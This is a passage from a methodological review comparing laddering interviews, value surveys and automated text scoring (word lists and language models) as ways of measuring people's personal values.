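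A laddering interview resembles both a rating and a ranking. As in a rating, respondents can mention any number of values without having to choose between them. But their time and patience are limited, so mentioning some values leaves less time for others, as in a ranking. Researchers who correlate ladder scores for different values should therefore expect distortion both from talkative respondents, who mention more values, and from this limit on how many values come up.

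### How consistent individuals are

Agreement of 0.96 about a group's priorities is little evidence that each member would answer similarly in both formats. The Australian and American experiments gave each format to different people, so they could not compare one person's two answers. According to the review in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, earlier studies of Rokeach's survey made that comparison and found that a person's two orderings agreed much less than the group averages did, mainly because people gave several values the same rating.

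*Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) provides the most detailed figures. In October 2006 a national sample of American adults saw five values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality) in sets of three and picked the most and the least important in each set. Each pair of values appears in three of the ten possible sets, so everyone chose between the same two values three times within a few minutes. None of the 812 people who finished the task was consistent on all ten pairs, and about five in six were consistent on at least half of them. Roughly 30 per cent made choices that did not form a clear order, because they preferred, say, freedom to equality and equality to morality, but morality to freedom.

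After the November election, 652 of the respondents ranked the same five values directly. Again, more people put freedom first than any other value. The median correlation between a person's earlier choices and later ranking was 0.70. The correlation was 0.9 or higher for 29 per cent of people but negative for 12 per cent, and six people nearly reversed their order. Two random orders of five values correlate negatively just under half the time, so there would be about as many negative correlations if a quarter of people had answered at random and the rest had been consistent.

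Some respondents may have changed their minds during the campaign. Jacoby checked this by looking at shifts in their political ideology and found only a weak relationship (−0.12). He attributes most of the inconsistency to measurement error. An earlier internet survey with a similar set of values produced more consistent answers, so the error depends on the sample or the conditions.

Retests with the same survey give a similar impression. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites three studies for the finding that rankings are more stable over time than ratings, though mostly by a small margin. One is a 1980 comparison of survey formats by J. Jolly and Thomas Reynolds, who later helped write the rules for laddering. Even rankings can shift considerably within a year, as those of the Michigan social work students did. If a person's ladders from this month do not match a survey from last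 month, some of the mismatch may come from the survey.

### What respondents think the words mean

The surveys compared so far used much the same words, so they could agree even if respondents understood those words in different ways. Thompson asked 14 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest to write a paragraph defining each item on the List of Values. For "security", one described being tucked in at night with the nightlight on and parents nearby. Another wrote about paid bills and an emergency fund, and several wrote about having people they could count on. Most said that a person has to earn respect, but three said it is owed to everyone.

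This was a small student project, and some participants wrote only a word or two. But it points to a weakness in Kahle's list, which, unlike Rokeach's and Schwartz's, doesn't explain what each value means. If two people both rate security 9, one may be thinking of burglars and the other of pensions. A laddering interview would probably tell them apart, because one would reach "security" from a door lock and the other from a savings account. So where the two methods disagree about security, laddering may give better information.

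The problem remains even when surveys explain their terms or use full sentences. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe how Schwartz and the European Social Survey replaced the survey's 21 portraits with 20 shorter ones. A German team tested the new wording in cognitive interviews, asking 21 people from different backgrounds to explain, in Arabic, German or Russian, how they understood the questions.

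Most participants understood the items as intended. Ukrainian refugees, however, asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they are now. One said that "traditions do not matter at the moment" because the family was living in a foreign culture. Another didn't know which state was meant in the item about a strong state that defends its citizens. The team added the word "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" means the country where the respondent lives. These respondents thought their answers depended on when and where they were asked, although values are supposed to hold across situations.

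A survey may not separate one value from the next, even when people understand the words. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, reanalysed the answers of 1,966 Germans. After dropping the weakest items, they found that the factors for tradition and conformity still correlated 0.76. Concern for society correlated 0.70 with protecting the environment, which is also part of universalism, and 0.69 with benevolence, which the theory counts as a different value. If a coder classifies the final answer in a laddering interview as benevolence and the survey classifies the same concern as universalism, the coder has hardly made an error. Comparisons between laddering interviews and surveys are therefore safer with Schwartz's four broad groups than with ten or 19 separate values.

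### Wanting, approving and making a good impression

People may call a goal important because they want it or because they think they ought to want it. Someone might rate helpfulness 6 out of 7 because they think decent people are helpful, even if they would rather not help. Researchers have disagreed about which of the two meanings defines a value. Moors and colleagues trace the dispute to the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who defined values as conceptions of the desirable, and to Rokeach, who stressed what a person prefers over its opposite.

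The questionnaires mix the two meanings of "important", desire and duty. The Schwartz survey is worded in terms of guiding principles, which sounds more like duty than desire. The older portraits often combined both in one item. Beierlein and colleagues quote one that begins "Having a good time is very important to him" and continues "He really wants to enjoy life". A respondent who wants to enjoy life but feels guilty about it cannot answer that item accurately. The 2025 revision cut nearly every portrait to a single sentence and began them all with "It is important to this person". This removes the double question, but "important" is still ambiguous. A respondent might, for example, agree out of duty that it is important "never to violate rules or regulations".

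Jacoby used a five-value survey that described the values as important "for our society", so a respondent could sincerely rank social order first for the country even if they put freedom first at home. Laddering starts with something the respondent already prefers, so its answers should lean towards what the respondent wants, at least until the interviewer's questions make them look for a respectable reason.

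Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is a further complication. Beatty and colleagues found some of it in both the List of Values and Rokeach's survey. Bouman and colleagues expected it to affect portraits less than direct ratings, because respondents judge how similar another person is to them instead of stating their own principles.

Their Dutch results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible answer) to 100 (the highest), egoistic values averaged 38 in the direct ratings and 39 in the portraits, and altruistic values averaged 74 and 75. Care for nature averaged 65 in the direct ratings and 59 in the portraits, while pleasure averaged 75 and 81. We would expect these last two differences if people exaggerate their concern for nature and play down their love of comfort when asked directly. But the differences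 are small, and the different labels on the two scales could have produced them.

This comparison can detect only the bias that portraits remove. If people flatter themselves equally in both formats, the two surveys will agree even though both are wrong, which can make them look more valid. If the wish to look good accounted for a tenth of the variation in benevolence scores on each of two surveys, it would add 0.10 to the correlation between them, even if they had nothing else in common. Respondents may also want to look good to a laddering interviewer, who questions them face to face, so the same bias could explain part of any agreement between ladders and surveys.

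Deliberately reflecting on their values may also change how people rate them and make the ratings less predictive, according to evidence cited by Bouman and colleagues. A laddering interview consists of an hour of such reflection, so researchers comparing it with a survey would do better to give half of the participants the survey first, or to leave a few weeks between the two.

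## Laddering compared with value ratings

A direct test would give the same few hundred people a laddering interview and a standard value survey, some weeks apart, and correlate the two results person by person. Foote and Lamb (2002) came close to this design in *Eliciting information about the values of HRM practitioners using laddering interviews*, using a questionnaire and then laddering interviews with human resources practitioners enrolled in a British professional qualification scheme. The interviews produced more detailed information and more specific goals. This favours interviewing, but it is little evidence that the two methods agree, because an interview adds detail whether it confirms or contradicts the questionnaire.

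The most complete group-level figures on agreement come from a company where some employees explained their work in laddering interviews and a larger number later rated the goals mentioned in those interviews. The figures compare goals, not people, so they can't show whether an employee who talks about quality also rates it highly.

### Goals at an information technology company

Van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga (2000), in *Sensemaking from Actions*, wanted to know what motivated the 900 employees of an information technology company. They distrusted general statements about work, so they began each interview with something the employee had done. "What is your job?" tends to produce a job description, so the interviewer went on to ask what the employee had been doing at a particular time, such as ten o'clock the previous morning. The interviewer then asked "Why do you do it this way?" and,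 after every answer, why that was important.

Researchers interviewed 25 randomly chosen employees and mapped the links between 54 concepts, each mentioned by at least six employees. "Bringing in orders" looked like the dominant goal.

To find out whether other interviews would have produced the same map, they split the sample at random into groups of 13 and 12 and compared the results:

agreement = 2 × (number found in both groups) / (number in group A + number in group B)

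Two small groups of colleagues mentioned much the same goals but connected them differently. Agreement on concepts was 0.82, the score two groups would get if one yielded 50 concepts and the other 48, with 40 in common (80/98). This figure slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers checked only concepts that at least six people had mentioned, and at stricter cut-offs agreement fell to between 0.62 and 0.79. Agreement on links was 0.55 at best and 0.43 at a stricter cut-off.

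The researchers then asked about the links in a questionnaire. Testing every pair of 54 concepts would have taken 2,862 questions. To shorten the list, they put the map on an overhead projector, covered it with paper and slid the paper down from the top until senior managers said they could recognise their own company. This left 24 goals and 552 possible links. Each respondent marked 184 of these links as right or wrong, such as the claim that keeping each other informed "is important in order to" satisfy the client. Of 248 employees who received the questionnaire, 146 returned it. Their answers were far more consistent than the interviews, with a correlation of 0.90 between the links' approval rates when the researchers split the replies in half.

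Nine months later, 143 of 410 employees returned a separate survey. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how important each goal was in their work, how self-evident it was, and how intensively they worked on it. One goal has no ratings, which leaves 23 for the comparison. If connectedness reflects importance, the goals with the most links should have the highest ratings.

| Measure of a goal | Importance | Self-evidence | Intensity of work | All three combined |
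|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the interviews | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Height on the interview map | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Links in the questionnaire | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Height on the questionnaire map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

*Correlations across 23 goals. Height is the number of steps up from the bottom of the map.*

No correlation in the two interview rows is statistically significant, but links in the questionnaire predicted the ratings almost as well as two value surveys predict each other's group averages.

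The number of links a goal had in the interviews correlated only 0.26 with the number it had in the link questionnaire (not shown in the table), although both were supposed to measure the same thing. The interviews therefore disagreed with the link questionnaire about as much as they disagreed with the ratings. Asking people about means and ends gives a different picture from asking what is important only when they have to come up with the means and ends themselves.

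Some individual goals show what the disagreement looked like.

| Goal | Links in the interviews | Links in the questionnaire | Mean importance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver quality | 25 | 29.7 | 6.66 |
| Bring in orders | 25 | 25.5 | 5.41 |
| Focus on a market | 13 | 15.0 | 4.10 |
| Satisfy the client | 11 | 27.3 | 6.54 |
| Be professional | 3 | 30.9 | 6.35 |
| Simplify the information flow | 1 | 13.0 | 4.58 |

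*Links in the questionnaire are the average number that respondents accepted, out of a possible 46.*

The methods gave similar results for quality, which mattered a great deal, and for information flow, which mattered rather little. They differed on bringing in orders, which tied for the most links in the interviews but came 17th of 23 in importance, and on professionalism, which hardly came up in the interviews but had more links than any other goal in the questionnaire.

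In *A Methodology for Assessing Organizational Core Values*, Van Rekom, Van Riel and Wierenga (2006) later presented the approach as a way to find the values people show in their daily work rather than those they profess, and compared it with traditional value surveys. They reported that the most central values were also the most important to employees and the most stable over time. But the centrality scores in these tests come from the link questionnaire, so the results don't show that interviews alone are valid.

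### Why the interviews and the ratings disagreed

The small sample of 25 interviews probably doesn't explain the low correlation with importance. If the true correlation were 0.91, and noise in the interviews alone had lowered it to 0.23, the reliability of the interview counts would be (0.23/0.91)², or about 0.06. But half of the links were reproduced when the researchers split the sample, which would be very unlikely with interviews that noisy.

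The small number of goals also adds uncertainty. With 23 goals, a correlation of 0.23 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.59. At the top of that range, the reliability needed is about 0.42, which is believable for 25 interviews, so noise and chance together could explain the gap. Two goals also have a large influence on the result. Without "bring in orders" and "focus on a market", the correlation, recalculated from the published scores, is about 0.45, although dropping goals after seeing that they don't fit isn't a fair test.

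In the interviews with Dutch students described earlier, van Rekom and Wierenga found a higher correlation, 0.60, between a concept's importance and the number of times it had served as an end. The two studies covered only 11 and 23 concepts, so their correlations are statistically compatible. The average, weighted by number of concepts, is roughly 0.35. This is only a rough guide because the studies counted different things, but a weak to moderate relationship at group level seems more likely than none.

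A change in the company's reward structure may also have lowered the rating of "bring in orders". When managers saw how prominent it was in the interviews, they decided that it had come to matter far too much to their staff. They immediately revised the reward structure to put more weight on profitability and client satisfaction and somewhat less on new business. If employees noticed the change before they filled in the ratings, the interviews had helped to alter what the ratings were meant to check, and the low score for orders would partly reflect the managers' success in changing their staff's priorities.

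The correlation of 0.91 may partly reflect the shared format of the two questionnaires. Van Rekom and colleagues regard the correlation as strong support for their method. They collected the ratings nine months after the links, which rules out a passing mood and makes it unlikely that people adjusted one set of answers to fit the other. But both questionnaires presented a ready-made list of goals and used the word "important". Anyone who thinks well of professionalism will readily agree that it is important for quality, good results and satisfied clients. Every respondent who was asked about the link from professionalism to good results accepted it. Across all 24 goals, people accepted about half of the links proposed to them, so counting the links may partly be an indirect way of collecting ratings.

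On average, employees also hardly distinguished between how important a goal was, how self-evident it was and how intensively they worked on it. The three ratings correlated between 0.91 and 0.96 across the goals, and a single factor explained 96 per cent of their variance. A better test would ask about links without using the word "important" and make people choose between goals to show which ones matter more.

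A tourism study shows that links and ratings are still not interchangeable. *Two means to the same end* (2000) compares two maps of what travellers look for in pleasure trips. One came from a questionnaire using the association pattern technique, in which people mark which features lead to which consequences and which consequences lead to which values. The other was drawn from correlations between importance ratings. The marked links gave a dense map that was more consistent than the one from correlations. A traveller may rate both sunshine and family life highly without seeing any connection between them, so ratings do not contain the information needed to draw the map, even if the map can predict the ratings.

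Finally, the 23 goals are not values in the psychologist's sense. "Submit offers" is a task, and "make profit" is a company aim. The interviewer asked why things were important "to you", but one manager's map includes "company growth" and "continuity for the organization", which suggests that people answered partly in their professional roles. The means-end order was also less clear than a ladder implies. In the questionnaire, over 90 per cent agreed that professionalism leads to quality, and over 90 per cent agreed with the reverse. Values such as security and benevolence might behave differently. Almost everyone endorses them, so their ratings vary less, but they are also less tied to a particular job. We therefore can't assume that the company's figures apply to Schwartz's ten values.

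### Managers who recognised their own ladders

The interviews in Bourne's (2002) doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, *An Exploration into the Relationship Between Managers' Personal Values and Their Interpretation*, did reach personal values. The 22 interviewees were senior managers at two multinationals, one selling consumer goods and the other technology. Each manager first described their career, then talked about the company's official values, and finally built three ladders.

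Bourne worried that questions about work would bring out the values of a manager's role. The first ladder usually began with three jobs or employers from the career story, but the others could start from holidays, films or family members. From there the questioning followed the usual pattern. One ladder that began with films ran:

fantastic visual effects → ingenuity → change → stimulation

Another manager preferred projects that involved people because she liked to see ideas make a difference, and she liked that because she wanted to make the world a better place. When asked why she wanted that, she laughed and said it was so deeply ingrained that she couldn't imagine not wanting it. Most ladders were about four rungs long.

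Bourne then wrote the top rungs on a clean sheet and asked what they looked like. All 22 managers recognised at least something of themselves, and one said, "That's very me!" Another saw "somebody who's pretty self-obsessed" and then added "human contact" to his list, which Bourne suspects may have been an attempt to look better. Two thought the values described who they wanted to be. One was disappointed to see the "Driver" that a psychometric test had once labelled him, because he believed he had changed. His remark is the closest the thesis comes to comparing a ladder with a questionnaire. Bourne sorted some of the results by Schwartz's value types, but none of the managers filled in Schwartz's survey.

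That the managers recognized these values as their own is weak evidence of accuracy. They had just said the words while the interviewer wrote them down in front of them, and it would have been odd to disown them a few minutes later. A more useful check would be to show each manager several sets of values, including some from other managers, and ask which set was theirs.

As a second check, Bourne read the managers' career stories for the values behind their decisions and compared these with the ladders. One marketing manager's ladders led to success and excitement, and he added recognition himself. He described turning round a failing market and then publicising the achievement in the company's internal magazines. In another post he had pushed through a strategy that the marketing director at head office opposed, and it had worked. A third ladder led him through a more relaxed life to "accepting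 others", which had little to do with his career. He called that value "more emerging".

The ladders matched the career story much less well for a technical support manager whom Bourne calls Ben Harrison. His ladders led to honesty, a simple life and living according to his beliefs, and he added tradition. Yet he had once taken a job with a company that looked for places to bury nuclear waste, although he disliked nuclear power, because he needed the money while he found something better. He left after three weeks. He left a later employer because he felt undervalued, and he liked his current one for its "protection", pay and benefits. Neither security nor being valued appeared in his ladders. Ben saw the conflict and said he couldn't afford the simple life he wanted.

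A value survey might have shown Ben's concern for security as well as his ideals, because it would have included direct questions about security. Or it might only have repeated the ideals. As in Ben's case, laddering can bring out values that a person sincerely holds but gives up when keeping them requires a large sacrifice.

Bourne overstates the case in calling the overall match "compelling evidence" that laddering reaches fundamental values. One researcher conducted the interviews, drew up the ladders and interpreted the career stories. The first ladder often started from the story, so the ladders and stories were not independent. Anyone who already knows that a manager's ladder ends in success will find success in a senior manager's career. A second researcher could have tried to match 22 anonymous sets of ladders to 22 anonymous career stories. Random guessing would get one right on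 average, so even seven or eight correct matches would have been impressive.

### Values missing from fixed lists

The managers' ladders did show what each manager saw as the opposite of a value, which a survey score would have hidden. Bourne recorded the opposite of every answer, as Hinkle had done in the 1960s and market researchers later mostly stopped doing. Of the eight ladders that ended in some form of achievement, only two had the obvious opposite, failure. The others had opposites such as "busy, but not achieving", "impotence", "fuzzy" and "being an administrator". In the fourteen ladders that ended in stimulation, the opposite was nearly always some form of boredom.

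Bourne concludes that many of these managers shared a value best described as avoiding boredom. Schwartz's survey would divide this value between two scores, achievement and stimulation, which belong to different broad groups. A coder who matched ladders to the survey by their top words alone would divide it the same way. If a manager said "achievement" in the interview and then rated stimulation highly, the two methods would appear to disagree even though the manager had been consistent.

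Value surveys also leave out some values. Bourne cites critics who complained that Rokeach's lists omit physical well-being, human rights, truth, and health and vitality. Rokeach apparently left out personal power because he doubted that anyone would admit to wanting it. The older Allport-Vernon-Lindzey scale sorts people by six idealised types, such as the theoretical and the aesthetic, and has no category for people who live for pleasure. Because the lists differ, which values score highest depends partly on which list people receive.

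Lists drawn up in one culture may also miss values that matter in another, which is a good reason to interview people before giving them a list. Watkins and Gnoth, in *Japanese Tourism Values*, used the means-end approach to study what drove the travel choices of Japanese tourists in New Zealand. They found some values common to many cultures and others particular to Japanese culture, and they argue that research has to cover both to explain what tourists notice and enjoy.

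A standard survey might still have judged the same tourists correctly, because a value with a distinctive local meaning can correlate with a general one. For example, the items that researchers in 18 countries added to Schwartz's survey fitted in with its existing values. To show that a survey misses a value, researchers would have to turn a value from the interviews into a survey item and find that it predicts choices that the existing scores do not. Until someone does this for the Japanese values, we can't tell whether they are new values or local versions of familiar ones.

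A listed value can also mean something different to respondents than the survey assumes. Bourne cites a finding by Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky that Israelis tended to associate "freedom" with security, while Germans associated it with self-direction. Asking respondents what the opposite of freedom is might solve this problem, but adding more items to the survey wouldn't.

### Being mentioned and being important

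Survey respondents rate the importance of values they are shown. In a laddering interview, respondents have to think of a value themselves, as a reason for whatever is being discussed. Psychologists use the term "salience" for how readily a value comes to mind. Important values tend to be salient, but salience also depends on the topic, what people take for granted, and what they have recently had to worry about.

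Professionalism had only three links in the interviews at the information technology company, perhaps because employees took it for granted. They rated it the second most self-evident of the 23 goals, and people seldom explain that they phoned a client in order to be professional. But self-evident goals did not generally have few links. Quality was rated the most self-evident and had 25, and across all the goals, self-evidence correlated slightly positively with the number of links.

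Bringing in orders could be a goal that is salient without being especially important to people. If an employer pays for new business, employees will have orders in mind and mention them when asked why they took a client to a golf clinic. When rating the same goal, they may reasonably say that other things matter more. Van Rekom and colleagues distinguish between the theory that governs people's actions and the theory they profess when asked, and in their view interviews about recent actions come closer to the first. The managers evidently thought they had learned something true about their staff from the interviews. Yet when employees were asked how intensively they worked on orders, they also gave a low score, 4.03 out of 7, which counts against the idea that orders secretly drove everyone. The average can hide differences, though, and a few people may have done most of the selling.

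A simple model shows how much salience could weaken the agreement between a person's ladder and the same person's ratings. Suppose the tendency to mention a value is the sum of two things, its importance to the person and the pull of the topic, which is how strongly the topic brings that value to mind. If the two are unrelated, and the pull varies between people k times as much as importance does (in variance), then

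correlation between tendency and importance = 1 / √(1 + k)

With k = 1 this is 0.71, and with k = 4 it is 0.45. An interview records only whether a person named the value, so the limits given earlier lower these figures further. They fall to 0.57 and 0.36 if half the sample names the value, and to 0.41 and 0.26 if one person in ten does. These results assume perfect ratings and no other noise, so a real study could easily find correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 between the two methods even when both work properly.

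Some topics make everyone more likely to name the same value, as parties do with belonging. Interviews about parties can still largely show who cares most about belonging, unless everybody names it. But belonging will rank too high for the group as a whole, and interviewing more people about parties won't correct that.

Researchers can reduce the influence of any one topic by using several. If the topics' influences are unrelated, averaging over four topics cuts the variance from this source to a quarter, which in the model raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.71. Bourne went some way towards this by mixing jobs, holidays and films, and by asking managers at the end of each interview whether any important value was missing. Few could add more than one, and the value they added had often already appeared on a lower rung of the ladder.

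While developing the method, Bourne also had a student volunteer complete 22 ladders over five days, starting from a wide variety of subjects. The ladders ended in only four values, all of which had appeared within the first five ladders. One student is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a person's ladders may soon start to reach the same values even when they start from different subjects.

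## Free writing and life stories compared with value surveys

Laddering studies often have only 20 to 30 interviewees, too few to show how well laddering and surveys agree about individuals. In a sample of 25, a correlation of 0.3 between naming a value and rating it has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. Studies comparing surveys with essays, life stories and online posts have had hundreds of participants. Their results are relevant to laddering because in both methods people respond without seeing a list of values, and researchers then code their words. However, a laddering interviewer asks people why something matters to them, and nobody asks the writers this.

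### From text to value scores

The simplest way to score a text is to count words from a list. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) built one from Schwartz's theory in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They took candidate words from his questionnaires, a published map of value terms and the most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each word to one of the ten values or rejected it. The researchers then kept the 1,068 words that tended to appear in the same texts as other words for the same value. A person's score for security is the share of security words in their text, adjusted for how many value words they use overall. "Safe" and "dangerous" both count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about it mention both.

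Other researchers derived the themes from the texts. For *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues recruited 767 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. They also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, with the tasks in random order. The researchers used software to identify 16 themes, such as faith, empathy, work and honesty, from words that often occurred in the same values essays. A person's score on a theme is the percentage of their words that belong to it.

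Boyd and colleagues print one participant's whole essay, which shows how crude this word counting is. "Participant Z" wrote 84 words and scored 4.76 per cent on work, against a sample average of 1.10. Judging by the theme's example words, that score comes from four words, which are "work", "hard" and "best" twice. Neither "best" is about work, as the writer is describing trying to stay positive and hoping for the best. The score for personal growth, more than double the average, comes from writing "life" three times and "live" twice. In an essay this short, each counted word adds 1.19 points, which is more than the average score for honesty.

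Models trained on labelled examples came after the word lists, and some could tell whether a writer was for or against a value. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes one that found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in Reddit forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy, where a word count might have found a lot of conformity. Language models, which came later, can use the whole sentence. A prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) asks a model to rate a text from 1 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, judging only the actions, trade-offs and reasoning in it and giving no credit for merely naming a value. The texts were a model's own responses, but the same instruction would suit an essay or an interview transcript.

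### Correlations value by value

Boyd and colleagues found only weak links between their themes and the survey. They report ranges for the correlations rather than exact figures, and count correlations of about 0.1 or stronger as links. Half of the 16 themes, including work, had no link to any of the ten survey values. Faith correlated positively with tradition and negatively with self-direction, as one would expect, and honesty correlated weakly with benevolence. The same themes had even fewer links to the survey values among 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the survey.

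Ponizovskiy and colleagues applied their word list to the same 767 people's essays, so the two studies are not independent evidence. They also scored the posts of 1,339 Facebook users who had taken the Schwartz survey and written at least 200 words.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, applied the same list to stories by psychology students in New Zealand. One group of 106 wrote about a positive experience and a great challenge. Another group of 152 described the seven memories most central to their lives, as if to a new friend. A third group of 150 made up stories about four pictures: a boxer, women in a laboratory, a couple by a river, and a nightclub. All three groups then filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

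| Value | Values and behaviour essays | Facebook posts | Two life events | Seven memories | Picture stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
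| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| **Average** | **0.16** | **0.07** | **0.07** | **0.12** | **0.01** |

*Correlation between a person's word-list score for a value and the same person's survey score. The essay and Facebook figures use scores corrected for each person's average; the other three use raw scores.*

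In samples of about 150, a correlation below 0.16 could easily be due to chance, so the individual correlations for the students mean little. The averages are more informative, and they are all low. Agreement is most clearly lacking for security, which has no correlation above 0.05 in any column.

A text score can also correlate with the wrong survey value. People who used many power words in their essays tended to rate self-direction (0.19) and universalism (0.15) highly, but not power. On Facebook, the use of benevolence words correlated more with ratings of tradition (0.17) and conformity (0.15) than with ratings of benevolence. Tradition words in essays matched the survey much better. Their use correlated with ratings of tradition (0.31), less strongly with conformity (0.18), and negatively with hedonism (−0.24), as Schwartz's circle predicts.

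Ponizovskiy and colleagues also correlated each person's ten text scores with their ten survey scores, to see how well the texts reproduced that person's order of priorities. The average correlation was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook. Much of this agreement came from priorities that most people share. After the researchers removed the average person's profile, the averages fell to 0.20 and 0.10. For comparison, they cite a 2014 study in which people close to the participants judged their values. The correlations in that study were 0.80 before this correction and 0.66 after it.

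### The group's priorities and the circle

Agreement was better for groups. In the three student samples, the average text scores for the ten values correlated between 0.52 and 0.62 with the average ratings, and benevolence ranked first on both measures. Achievement was always among the top three values in the stories, but only fifth or sixth in the ratings. Fischer and colleagues point out that a story about a great challenge is likely to be about succeeding. The pictures of a boxer and a laboratory probably had a similar effect.

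The word list itself also affects the order of the values. It has 140 words for self-direction and 85 for security, and some words are much more common in English than others. Benevolence scores rise with the number of words about family (a correlation of 0.57 across several collections of texts). Few people can tell their life story without mentioning their family, so benevolence might have come first even among students who cared little about it.

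To test whether Schwartz's circle reappears in the stories, Fischer and colleagues mapped the correlations between the ten text scores and compared each map with the theory. The congruence coefficients were 0.88, 0.84 and 0.86. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) repeats the convention that anything above 0.85 counts as a replication. That threshold is too low, because the coefficient compares distances between points, which are never negative, so even unrelated maps score high. If we place ten values evenly around a circle and then shuffle them at random, the shuffled circle scores about 0.89 on average against the original.

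The separate dimensions give a better idea of the fit. They correlated between 0.32 and 0.71 with the theory's dimensions, even after the researchers had rotated each map to match the theory as closely as possible. Power and achievement should be neighbours, but in the stories about two life events they lay almost at opposite ends of one dimension. So did tradition and security, which should also be neighbours, in the seven memories. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had far more text, including over 100 million words of fiction, and could make out the theory's two main conflicts in every collection they mapped. However, they judged this by eye, and in three of five collections self-enhancement lay closer to conservation than to openness.

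The circle describes people's ratings and may not apply to stories. A student can pursue achievement at university and benevolence at home, and a life story will include both.

### Language models and a month of chat

Word counts are now a dated method of automated scoring, since language models can interpret an essay's meaning. Studies comparing these interpretations with people's own questionnaire answers are still small. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal networks, chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day. Its instructions were to be a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages, about work, food, games and worries. A language model then used each person's chats to fill in the 57-item questionnaire as that person, and the researchers compared its answers with the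 person's own.

The two matched exactly in 30 per cent of cases and to within one point, on the six-point scale, in 64 per cent. Random ratings would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and to within a point 44 per cent of the time, so the model did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. Agreement was best for humility and achievement, with weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, of 0.48 and 0.41. Yun and colleagues also report an overall correlation of about 0.58. This figure pools the values, so it can be high merely because most people put benevolence above power, and it isn't comparable with the correlations in the table.

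When participants had not talked about a value, the model tended to rate it as unimportant to them. One man had never mentioned national security, and the model answered 2 out of 6 for him, explaining that it was "not really something I think about". His own answer had been 5, but he began to doubt himself after reading the explanation. Another participant rated caring for nature 6 and the model rated it 2, although he had expected his talk about meditation to suggest otherwise. Ladders have the same missing-data problem, but here a fluent explanation makes the missing data harder to notice. This matters more when an AI system acts on the estimate.

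The survey results were sometimes wrong too. One woman realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another had rated nature 5 but thought the model's 2 was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. When the 20 participants saw both profiles without labels, 15 chose the one from their survey answers as the better picture of them and five chose the model's.

*EAVIT* (2025) reports that software could recover the values of simulated people from their comments on 20 social topics. A language model wrote the comments in character, based on the survey answers of 20 real individuals. The result suggests that automated scoring can work when a text was written to express a known set of values, but it is not evidence that people's own words express the values they rate highly.

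### Poor scoring or a real difference

Low correlations could mean that the scoring misses values in the text. They could also mean that people mention different values from those they endorse, just as salience and importance differed in the interviews about work.

Poor scoring explains part of the weak agreement with surveys. Students writing about two life events used an average of one security word and half a tradition word each, too few to tell people apart. The scores are also unstable. Among 1,235 bloggers, corrected word-list scores from one year correlated only 0.32 on average with those from the next. If the essay scores are as unreliable as the blog scores and the survey's reliability is 0.61, correcting for unreliability raises the average correlation from 0.16 to about 0.36, and the Facebook correlation from 0.07 to 0.16.

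Better scoring also seems to extract more information about values from the same kind of text. Ponizovskiy and colleagues summarise earlier work on 799 Reddit users in which no single word category correlated above 0.18 with a survey value. Combined, the categories explained 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in survey scores, equivalent to a correlation of around 0.4. Some of that may come from fitting the weights to those particular users. The people in the 2014 study who judged someone close to them did far better than any word count, so the values people endorse must show in ways that others can notice. But these judges already knew the person well, and rating values on a questionnaire may itself have increased agreement.

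But scoring can't explain why the same word list worked so much better on some texts than on others. The essayists wrote only about 206 words each, and half of the task was about their week, yet the average correlation was 0.16. The picture stories were longer, at 304 words, but the correlation was 0.01. The accounts of seven memories ran to 2,000 words, and the correlation was 0.12. Being asked about values apparently matters more than writing a lot, as we would expect if people usually write about what the topic calls for. This comparison is the best evidence here for a real difference, although the samples also differed in age, country and questionnaire.

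Boyd and colleagues offer another argument that the difference between the text scores and the survey scores is real. Themes from the values essays were linked to 14 of the 27 themes in the essays about the past week, while the survey scores were linked to only six. If the text scores were mostly noise, they should have been linked to fewer themes than the survey scores. However, the same person wrote both essays, often within the same half hour. Someone who likes to write about family will do so in both, whatever they value, and this adds links between the essays but not between the survey and the essays.

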